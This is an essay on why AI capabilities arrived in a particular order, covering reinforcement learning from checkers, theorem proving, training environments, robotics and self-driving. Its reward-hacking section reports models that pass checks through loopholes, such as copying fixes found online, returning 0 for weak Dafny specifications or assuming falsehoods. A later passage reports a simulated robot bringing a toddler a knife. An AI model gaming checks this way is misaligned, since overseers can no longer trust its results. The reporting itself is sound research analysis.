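Yao's history is a participant's account, not an experiment. Networks and computing budgets also grew greatly between OpenAI's release of Universe in 2016 and the first models that could operate a computer, so this growth may explain part of the later success. Still, the failure of Universe is hard to reconcile with a feedback explanation limited to simulators and checkers. The broader version fits better because the prior came from text and code that developers could collect cheaply. A defender of the difficulty explanation can reply that the resources needed for each scored attempt hardly mattered until pretraining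 had reduced N.

### Training on checked answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good example of the method because its developers added so little else. It began as a pretrained model, and nobody gave it worked solutions to copy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they used GRPO, the method that compares attempts at the same task. The training repeats these steps:

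1. The model attempts each of 32 questions 16 times. It has to write out its reasoning and then mark its final answer, so that a program can find it.
2. The program gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus a score for following the format.
3. The program turns each score into an advantage:

   advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

4. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages the rest, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.

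A correct attempt changes the model more when correct attempts are rare. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct. Counting only the points for correctness, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26.

DeepSeek used questions that a program could mark. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles, along with 8,000 bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. It also had to build some of the checkers. For 7,655 contest problems without public tests, it had a language model write programs that generated possible tests. It then discarded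 tests that rejected correct human solutions and, from the rest, chose tests that caught incorrect ones.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also became much longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it to do so. Guo and colleagues credit hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, but they also think that the pretrained model already had much of the potential. The starting score supports this view, because if every question had a success rate of 15.6%, about 93% of groups of attempts would have contained both a success and a failure at the start of training.

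DeepSeek's programming results are some of the better evidence that the speed of feedback matters. Its finished model, R1, outperformed 96.3% of human competitors on the contest site Codeforces, where a program can test a short solution quickly. But R1 was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, at software engineering tasks such as fixing bugs in real projects. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the long time each evaluation took, which had kept them from doing much reinforcement learning on such tasks. The learner, the method and the programming languages were largely the same in both cases, but scoring an attempt took much longer for software engineering. The comparison isn't perfect, because repairing a large project is also a longer and more complicated task than solving a contest problem.

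### Learning to prove theorems

A written proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, but Lean can check a proof written as code. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepMind turned Lean into an environment for AlphaProof. At each step, Lean displays the current assumptions and the statements that remain to be proved. AlphaProof responds with a tactic, a short command that might split a statement into two simpler ones. It loses a point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs, and the attempt ends when Lean accepts the proof or time runs out. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, while a search program explores the most promising sequences, much as AlphaGo Zero explored moves.

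AlphaProof needed a huge supply of separate problems, unlike a Go program, which starts every game from the same empty board and gets a suitable opponent by playing itself. People had written very few problems in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million from ordinary language. It produced some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check either result whether or not the statement matched the original problem.

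AlphaProof also had a strong prior. Its network first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then copied about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Reinforcement learning took roughly 80,000 days of work by a single TPU, Google's AI chip, which is equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof could then practise on simpler or more general variants of the problem it was trying to solve. Even so, extra computing bought less and less on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

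| Average computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% |

The computing budget in the last row is 360,000 times that in the first, but AlphaProof solved fewer than twice as many problems with it. With the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved all three problems in algebra and number theory, each after two or three days of practice, but solved neither of the two in combinatorics.

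Lean checks proofs in all three subjects, so checking speed can't explain this gap. Combinatorics may have been inherently harder, or AlphaProof may have started with a weaker prior for it, since problems about arrangements can be awkward to express in Lean. In either case, the order in which AlphaProof mastered these subjects depended mostly on N.

### Results by late 2026

The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his research papers and verifying their proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that within five years AI would be finding the proofs itself. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 came with a complete Lean version. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents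 found the solution in 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent.

A month later OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, some with Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that the AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have failed at more than 3,000 others.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a question about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

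determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with n rows, each is a sum of n! products (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and they differ only in their plus and minus signs. The signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so the number of steps needed to compute it grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n³. Since the 1970s, theorists had wondered whether the permanent has a similar shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's result, which is that any method using additions and multiplications needs at least this many steps for large n, where a is some positive constant:

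2^(a × (log n)^(4/3))

A polynomial n^k equals 2^(k × log n), with logarithms to base 2. As n grows, (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

Another result followed within days. In October, OpenAI had found a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, and in November it proved that the method's exponent, 2.25, could not be improved. Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the possibility of such a proof had never occurred to him.

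But the most famous question in the field, whether P equals NP, was still open in early December. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Lean could check a proof of this too, so it probably differs from VP ≠ VNP only in difficulty.

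AI also made some of the checking easier. Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to spell out even the obvious steps. Computational Complexity's post *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short calculation that any expert can see is fast, but proving this in Lean is very complicated. Fortnow offered this as a reason why one of OpenAI's October results had come without a Lean proof, but OpenAI released one before he had finished the post. How much work a check takes therefore depends partly on the learner, since a capable model can do the translation into Lean that used to take experts months.

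Proofs about software also became easier to produce. In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years. Models did less well when the standard was human approval. FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched the same month, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. Besides checking that code passes its tests, maintainers consider things like whether its design will cause trouble later.

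### Environments made to order

Compilers and Lean existed before anyone wanted to train AI with them. Most office work had no equivalent, so companies started building checkers one task at a time. Barber and Denain found that mathematics and code came first, and that office tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records had since become a major area of growth. Companies build copies of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal for models to practise on. In the Airbnb copy, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom home in a city for certain dates, and a program checks its answer.

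| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Hundreds of tasks can share one copied website, which spreads out its cost. If a $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks and the model attempts each of them 320 times, the copy adds about $3 to the cost of an attempt. A laboratory may discard a task once the model succeeds at it about 70% of the time. Quality is hard to maintain. One researcher complained that many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful, and one supplier said that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work.

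About a decade after Universe, developers now train models directly to use computers, in environments like these. The skill still lagged in 2025, when the essay *Computer Use* contrasted gold-medal results in mathematics with models' trouble operating ordinary software.

Developers now use AI to create tasks as well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to work on a computer through typed commands, sometimes taking 300 or more actions per task. A program made new tasks by adding steps to the solution of an existing task, then rewriting the tests and instructions to match. It kept a new task only if the solution passed the tests on a fresh machine. A language model then reviewed 15,000 candidates and accepted only 5,902 at first, because many had unstated requirements, leaked answers or tests too weak to show that the work was done. The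 researchers repaired or replaced the rest to reach a full set of 15,000.

Practice on these tasks was slow, and a single batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of machine time. In the first run, which scored each attempt only as a pass or a fail, the model never did better than it had after copying examples. Yang and colleagues then scored attempts by the number of individual tests they passed and used a second network to estimate how well an attempt was going. In the later run, success on a separate set of 89 tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The two runs also used different tasks, so the new scoring may not be the only reason the later run did better.

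The trade in environments makes it harder to treat feedback cost as an independent cause of progress. One supplier told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and office work is both. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If models then improve at spreadsheets, low feedback cost will have helped, but that cost will have fallen because developers expected to make money from spreadsheets. Comparisons between fields made after this spending will therefore attribute to feedback cost some of the progress that commercial interest caused.

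A fairer comparison would use the price of creating good feedback before anyone has paid for it. Spreadsheets still do well on that measure, since $300,000 is very little for a large AI company. Medicine does badly, because no supplier can sell a simulated patient that responds to a new drug as a real one would. Companies may also pay for expensive feedback if they expect enough profit, so the price of an environment matters most when two fields look about equally valuable.

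### Reward hacking and weak specifications

Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as their main concern about quality. A model asked to fix a bug might search the internet for the solution, or look through the project's history for a later version that contains the fix. Either way it passes the tests, and training makes the trick more likely next time. Suppliers usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

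In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a model found easy ways to satisfy the checker even though the checker required a formal proof that each program was correct. Tan, then a student at MIT, trained the model to write programs in the language Dafny. Each task comes with a specification, an exact description of what the program must do, and Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. During training, the average score on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

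Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks as they changed during training. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a specification that only required the result to be zero or more. The model returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a function in the specification that already calculated it. The model also received partial credit for programs that compiled but didn't pass verification, which encouraged it to produce safe templates.

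Tan had another language model filter a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks, removing those that were trivial, leaked too much of the answer or didn't match their descriptions, which left 1,149. Of the 677 tasks from the source used in the original experiment, it kept 196. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the score on unseen tasks peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The filtered tasks were harder as well as better specified, so we can't tell from the lower scores how much of the original 58.1% came from loopholes.

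The model could still learn from verification once the tasks were sound. In a later experiment, Tan used a larger model, let it make up to four attempts at each task and gave it the verifier's error messages between attempts. It solved 5.4% of unseen tasks before reinforcement learning and 32.5% at its best afterwards. Tan also added a penalty for altering the specification or telling Dafny to assume something false, since anything can be proved from a false assumption.

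AlphaProof could practise on mistranslated statements because its goal was to get better at proving things in general. When somebody needs a particular result, the statement has to be right. Mathematicians can check a statement such as VP ≠ VNP by reading it and its definitions closely, though even this can take a lot of work. Tan recounts that in one well-known project, a team of experts took a month to translate just the statement of a key theorem into Lean. A specification for a large program can be much longer, and each omission gives a learner another loophole. Better learners will probably find more of these loopholes, so developers may have to spend more on checkers as models improve.

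Checkers also don't test for qualities that nobody has specified. In October, mathematicians complained that OpenAI's papers were badly written, including some whose proofs Lean had accepted. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) replies that people's early proofs are often messy too. Fortnow thought Claude was perhaps worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems, but better at explaining the proofs.

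## Robots: why walking and flying came before handling objects

By 2022 robots could climb stairs and win drone races, but in late 2026 they still had trouble loading a dishwasher. One difference is that researchers trained the walking and flying robots mostly in simulators, which imitate air and solid ground much better than they imitate fingers closing on a wet glass. A general gap between mental and bodily work can't explain the order, because all of these skills are physical. Moravec's evolutionary argument doesn't explain it either, since animals walked long before any of them had hands.

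### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator moves its model of the world forward in small steps, typically a few thousandths of a second each. In every step, it:

1. adds up the forces on each object, such as gravity and the push of the motors;
2. finds the places where objects touch;
3. calculates the contact forces there, which stop solid objects from passing through each other and resist sliding;
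4. updates each object's velocity and position.

For an object of mass m under a total force F, with steps of length Δt, the update is:

new velocity = velocity + (F / m) × Δt

new position = position + new velocity × Δt

A drone in mid-air touches nothing, so the simulator needs to model only gravity, rotor thrust and air resistance. If the simulator gets air resistance slightly wrong, the real drone drifts a little and then corrects its course. A walking robot touches the ground at only a few points at a time, and if one foot slips by a centimetre, it can usually recover with its next step.

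Handling an object depends much more on the exact contact forces than walking or flying does. The maximum friction between two surfaces is the force pressing them together multiplied by μ, the coefficient of friction. Suppose two robot fingers hold a 300-gram glass, which weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the real glass is wet and μ is 0.4, each finger needs 3.7 newtons, and a robot that learned in the simulator to press with 3.2 will drop it.

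Small errors in position matter too. If a hard finger and the glass together give way by one millimetre under 10 newtons, placing the finger half a millimetre too far out weakens the grip by 5 newtons, which is more than the glass needs. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, also writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that an error of under a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it. He adds that such simulations can look realistic while being physically wrong.

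Soft materials take far more computation to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe where a rigid block is and which way it faces. A towel modelled as a 50-by-50 grid of points needs 7,500 numbers for its position alone, and any part of it can touch any other part.

### Practising under many versions of physics

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the causes of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance outside the simulator, and the remedies for it. The main remedy is to vary the simulated physics during training, which researchers call domain randomisation. If ξ stands for one set of physical properties, such as friction, weight and sensor error, training looks for the control network with the highest average score over many values of ξ:

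average over ξ of score(network, ξ)

Nobody has to know the exact friction of the real floor, provided that it falls within the range the robot practised on.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different coefficient of friction, from 0.5 to 1.25. They also added errors to the sensor readings and shoved each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to a metre per second in each direction.

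Varying the physics can make a robot grip too hard. If μ for the glass could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot will learn to press with at least 4.9 newtons, which is safe for a wet glass but may crush a paper cup. It also needs more practice, because it has to learn a movement that works under many conditions. Such caution is less of a problem for walking robots, since a firmer step rarely damages the floor.

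Some parts of a robot are so complicated that researchers measure their behavior instead of calculating it from equations. The motors in Rudin and colleagues' robot drive its joints through springs, which are hard to simulate, so the team modeled the motors and springs with a neural network. Such networks are usually trained on recordings of the real motors, so even the biggest successes of simulated practice used some real data.

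### Walking, racing and turning a cube

Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal by simulating thousands of copies on one GPU. Earlier work on similar skills had taken 12 to 120 hours of training, but this team needed under 4 minutes for flat ground and under 20 for slopes, stairs and obstacles. Each copy started on easy ground, moved to a harder level when it crossed its patch, and dropped back if it covered less than half the required distance. The stairs grew from 5 to 20 centimetres per step. The team found it essential to start with easier ground. Straka and colleagues also started with an easier version of their task, by moving the bases closer together in Generals.io.

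*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that steers with its own camera and sensors. The team trained it in a simulator and used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Swift won 15 of 25 races against champion pilots (Digital Trends, *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*). They raced in June 2022 on an indoor course built for the occasion (University of Zurich, *Drone race*). To win anywhere, Swift would still have to cope with conditions including wind, changing light and other drones, according to the researcher Guido de Croon (Scimex, *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*). In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology, where de Croon works, beat three former Drone Racing League champions in Abu Dhabi.

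*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI robot hand that also learned only in simulation. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network had to turn them without dropping the cube. Training started with a single version of the hand and cube. Whenever the network did well enough, the training software automatically widened the range from which it randomly chose properties such as the cube's size and friction. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to the real cube during an attempt.

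| Skill | Simulated practice | Training time | Result on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on rough ground | 17 to 68 days | Under 20 minutes | Walked successfully |
| Drone racing | 100 million steps | 50 minutes | Won 15 of 25 races |
| Turning a Rubik's cube | About 13,000 years | Several months | Solved 20% of the hardest scrambles, 60% of easier ones |

The figure for walking comes from the number of training steps, at 50 steps per simulated second, and depends on how much the robots practiced between updates.

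### Harder to simulate or harder to do?

The robot hand practised for between 70,000 and 280,000 times as long as the walking robot and was less reliable afterwards. Both practised in simulation, but the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks that handling is intrinsically harder, because much of the hand's practice went into compensating for the simulator's errors. With an accurate simulator, the network could have practised with one version of the cube instead of a huge range of them. A poor simulator therefore increases N and also makes the practice less useful. The comparison is further weakened because the two teams used different methods, two years apart.

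A fairer comparison would give one learner both kinds of task. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Claude plays robotics*, where they connected general language models to several simulated robots, including a humanoid and an arm in a kitchen. When the models had to control the humanoid's joints without a trained controller, none of them ever got it up from the floor. When they steered the arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models were therefore about as bad at controlling a body as at handling objects. Walking became easy once they could send commands such as "forward" or "turn" to a trained controller, and such controllers are widely available for four-legged robots.

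This result supports the feedback explanation, because accurate simulators that take little compute made it possible to produce many reliable walking controllers. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the arm was bolted down and accepted commands about where to move its gripper, which is easier than setting the force in each of a humanoid's 29 joints.

Difficulty clearly matters among handling tasks. In July 2026, Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini Robotics 2 on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The bulb and the hand were the same, and an attempt at either task should take about the same resources. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot must first line up the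 threads.

Other handling tasks have turned out to be easier than experts expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who had designed tests that he thought would require a sense of touch, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence solved them within months using cameras alone. A neural network learned each task by copying hundreds of examples, each of which a person had to produce by steering the robot. That is far less practice than the robot hand's 13,000 simulated years, so part of the apparent difficulty of handling objects came from practising in simulation instead of on real robots.

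These results suggest that ease of simulation explains the early arrival of walking and flying better than task difficulty does, but that difficulty explains much of the variation among handling tasks. The two causes overlap, because a task that needs precise contact is hard for the robot to perform and hard for people to simulate.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots can't learn to handle objects from the internet the way language models learned to write, because recordings of people rarely include the forces and joint movements involved. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest collection of recordings of remote-controlled robots that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on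 would take 100,000 years.

The Robot Report notes that technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang expect general-purpose robots much sooner than Goldberg does, through methods like those behind chatbots. Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce such robots and disputes only the date. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, an interview (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), still gives the data shortage as the main reason robotics has had no ChatGPT moment.

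Companies can shorten the 100,000-year wait by buying more robots. With 100,000 of them recording around the clock, it would take one year. Money is a more serious limit. Zhang, Ma and colleagues put the cost of usable recordings at $117 to $290 per hour, so 100,000 years of them would cost between $102 billion and $254 billion. That is a huge sum when the equivalent data for language models was almost free, although a few large companies could pay it if they were confident of the result.

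Robots may not need that much data. The estimate treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of folding towels, but a robot that starts from a pretrained model has already learned what a towel is and where people keep it, so its recordings only have to supply the movements. The key and peanut-butter results also suggest that robots need less data than the estimate implies. But learning one task in one setting from hundreds of demonstrations doesn't show that a robot could learn every household task from a moderate number.

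Researchers hope to fill the gap from several sources:

- **Videos of people.** YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, and much of it shows people cooking or folding laundry. But software can't yet recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture.
- **Working robots.** A robot that earns money can collect data for nothing extra. Over four years, the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data from over 100 million packages. Since they mostly repeat one job, the data is much less varied than the internet.
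- **Learned video simulators.** A neural network watches many recordings and learns to predict what a camera would see after each movement of the robot. Nobody has to write down how a towel folds, because the network picks it up from examples.

Learned simulators could greatly reduce the cost of practice, but they need recordings too, and they are least reliable for events that rarely appear in them. A video can also look right while the forces in it are impossible, the same problem Goldberg identifies in ordinary simulators. So far the evidence is better for the narrower use in the PyRUA-DataFarm experiment, where a conventional simulator supplied the movements and a video model only redrew the images.

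### What robots could do by late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the model controlled humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model tracked the workflow. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order, succeeding 96% of the time.

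The company has not disclosed how many attempts there were, how long they took or how fast the line was moving, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A 96% success rate may also be too low for a factory. If a car needs 20 brackets and each has an independent 4% chance of going wrong, only 44% of sets will be completed without mistakes. With a 99.9% success rate per bracket, that figure would rise to 98%.

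Progress on other handling tasks was uneven. Compared with an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Google also used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse failed attempts. Gasgoo describes this as a way to speed up development, and it would make feedback easier to get for every later robot model.

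General language models can also control robots directly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice episodes per task in a simulator and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each of ten tasks in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

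Practice and testing both took place in the simulator, so the sim-to-real gap can't explain these failures. The models had little practice, but they had just as little with the toy piano and the abacus, and Astra performed perfectly on both. Pressing a key or sliding a bead requires much less control over contact than picking up a shirt.

Results on physical robots were weaker but improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one rating. On a real-robot test, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Systems made no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but in the next three months the leading system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. Playground calculates that if this pace held for another year,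 the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks for about $12 each. A trend less than three months old is a weak basis for that forecast, and at the slower pace of the previous two years, the best system would finish only about a quarter of them.

### Do general models need less practice?

If general models can control robots after five practice episodes, robotics may not need its own internet-sized dataset. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings. Language models control robots by writing code, so practice with software tests probably also gave them some robot skills. Progress in robotics would then depend less on feedback from robots and more on feedback from programming, which is much easier to get.

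However, the newest leaders are better at controlling robots than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above the trend, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times what the trend predicts. Playground suggests that developers have started to train these models specifically for robots, but its public data can't confirm this. If they have, some of the recent progress came from task-related practice.

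Specialised training still helped most with complicated handling. In October 2026, *RoboColiseum*, a simulated test, compared four general models with Paimon, a model built for robots. The general models were better at following instructions and judging space, but all four trailed Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions hinted that it should use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so it could already make the movement and had lacked only knowledge that words could supply.

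Other tests favour the general models. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, cite research in which GPT-6 Astra beat the best specialised models at handling objects. But when Berman and colleagues had general models supervise a specialised one, the pair did worse overall than the specialised model alone. The specialised model lost most of its performance under older supervisors, while the best recent ones preserved most of it and helped with tasks that it couldn't do by itself. General models have reduced the practice needed for planning and simple movements, but the dishwasher and laundry results suggest that they have reduced it less for tasks that depend on contact.

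### Self-driving cars

Driving did not come early, even though feedback for it is easy to get. A car normally touches only the road, so its motion is fairly easy to simulate, and cameras on ordinary cars can record huge amounts of human driving. Engineers can also replay a recorded junction thousands of times with small changes, such as a pedestrian stepping out a second sooner. Other people are hard to simulate, because a recorded pedestrian won't react when the car does something new.

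Basic driving came early. In 2007, nine years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, six driverless cars finished a race through mock city streets with other traffic. But Waymo didn't offer driverless taxi rides to the general public until 2020. According to Goldberg, its cars still relied on remote staff for guidance in unfamiliar situations in 2025, and on conventional engineering as well as learning.

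The long delay had more to do with reliability than with learning to steer. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol and still made history, while a taxi that crashed on one trip in five would be useless. The failures that matter most are also very rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a system has r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a system is no worse than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need:

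n = 3 / r = 300 million miles without a death

A thousand taxis that each covered 240 miles a day would take almost three and a half years to gather this evidence. Simulated crashes can speed up training, but they can't fully replace the evidence from real driving, because the most dangerous situations may be ones nobody thought to simulate. Feedback on safety therefore takes much longer to collect than feedback on ordinary driving skill, and AI reached ordinary skill first.

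### Speed, hardware and safety

Robots face several other delays that have little to do with learning. Motors wear out, fingers break and batteries run down, so even a robot with a perfect control network needs repairs and spare parts. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledged in July that its robots still had to become faster. A general model adds another delay because it has to work out each command before sending it, and *Robot-Use Agents* lists slow responses and lower reliability among the main limits of this approach. Berman and colleagues calculated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested managed fewer than one. They could run the test only by pausing the simulator between commands, which is impossible with a real robot that is falling.

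Language models also behave less safely when they control a body. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written scenarios. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these aren't everyday rates. But a company can't responsibly put such a robot in thousands of homes to collect data, and until it can, someone will have to watch each hour of practice around people.

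## Does feedback cost explain the order better than its rivals?

In robotics, the skills that simulators imitate well came first. The feedback explanation extends this claim to all of AI. It assumes that the resources needed for each attempt, c, vary more between fields than the number of attempts, N; that capabilities arrived first where c was low; and that no third factor, such as money or research attention, produced the pattern. All three assumptions face serious objections.

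### Does price vary more than the number of attempts?

The known prices span a much wider range than the known values of N. If one euro is counted as one dollar, a clinical trial costs about 1.4 trillion times as much as an arcade game. N ranges from about 200 demonstrations for one robot skill to the 5.5 billion games DeepNash played, a factor of 27.5 million.

But this result depends on including medicine. Without it, the most expensive attempt is at the software task, costing $7.50, about 300,000 times as much as an attempt at the arcade game, and N then varies more than c. The range of N is also probably too narrow, because the comparison leaves out tasks that need billions of expensive attempts. AI hasn't learned those tasks yet, so nobody knows their N.

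A defender of the cost explanation can reply that price limits how large N can be. With $10 million, a developer can buy about 400 billion arcade games, 3.5 million robot demonstrations or 1.3 million software attempts, but less than a third of one clinical trial. At that price, no system could learn to design treatments by running trials, even if the task were otherwise easy. This reply explains why games came before medicine, but not why code came before robots, since a robot demonstration costs less than a software attempt.

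### Comparing fields at equal human time

The second premise has obvious exceptions, since Go simulators, compilers and proof assistants all existed for decades before a learning system could use them well. A defender can answer that easily obtained feedback gives a task an advantage only over others of similar difficulty. Testing that answer requires comparing tasks that are about equally hard.

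METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, came fairly close in July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares fields by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes. METR collected published scores from nine existing tests and fitted this curve to them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

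A model's chance of completing a task depends on the time the task takes a person (t), the model's horizon (h) and β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's earlier work on software, β averaged 0.6. At that value, a model with a 100-minute horizon has a 65% chance of completing a 50-minute task, a 35% chance at 200 minutes and a 23% chance at 400 minutes. Where a test had published only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. It also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For self-driving, it used a different measure, based on the time between failures of Tesla's software.

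| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, software | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold gap takes almost two years to close, so computer use was about two years behind. Self-driving was falling further behind, because a tenfold improvement would take it about five and a half years, compared with 13 months at the four-month doubling rate.

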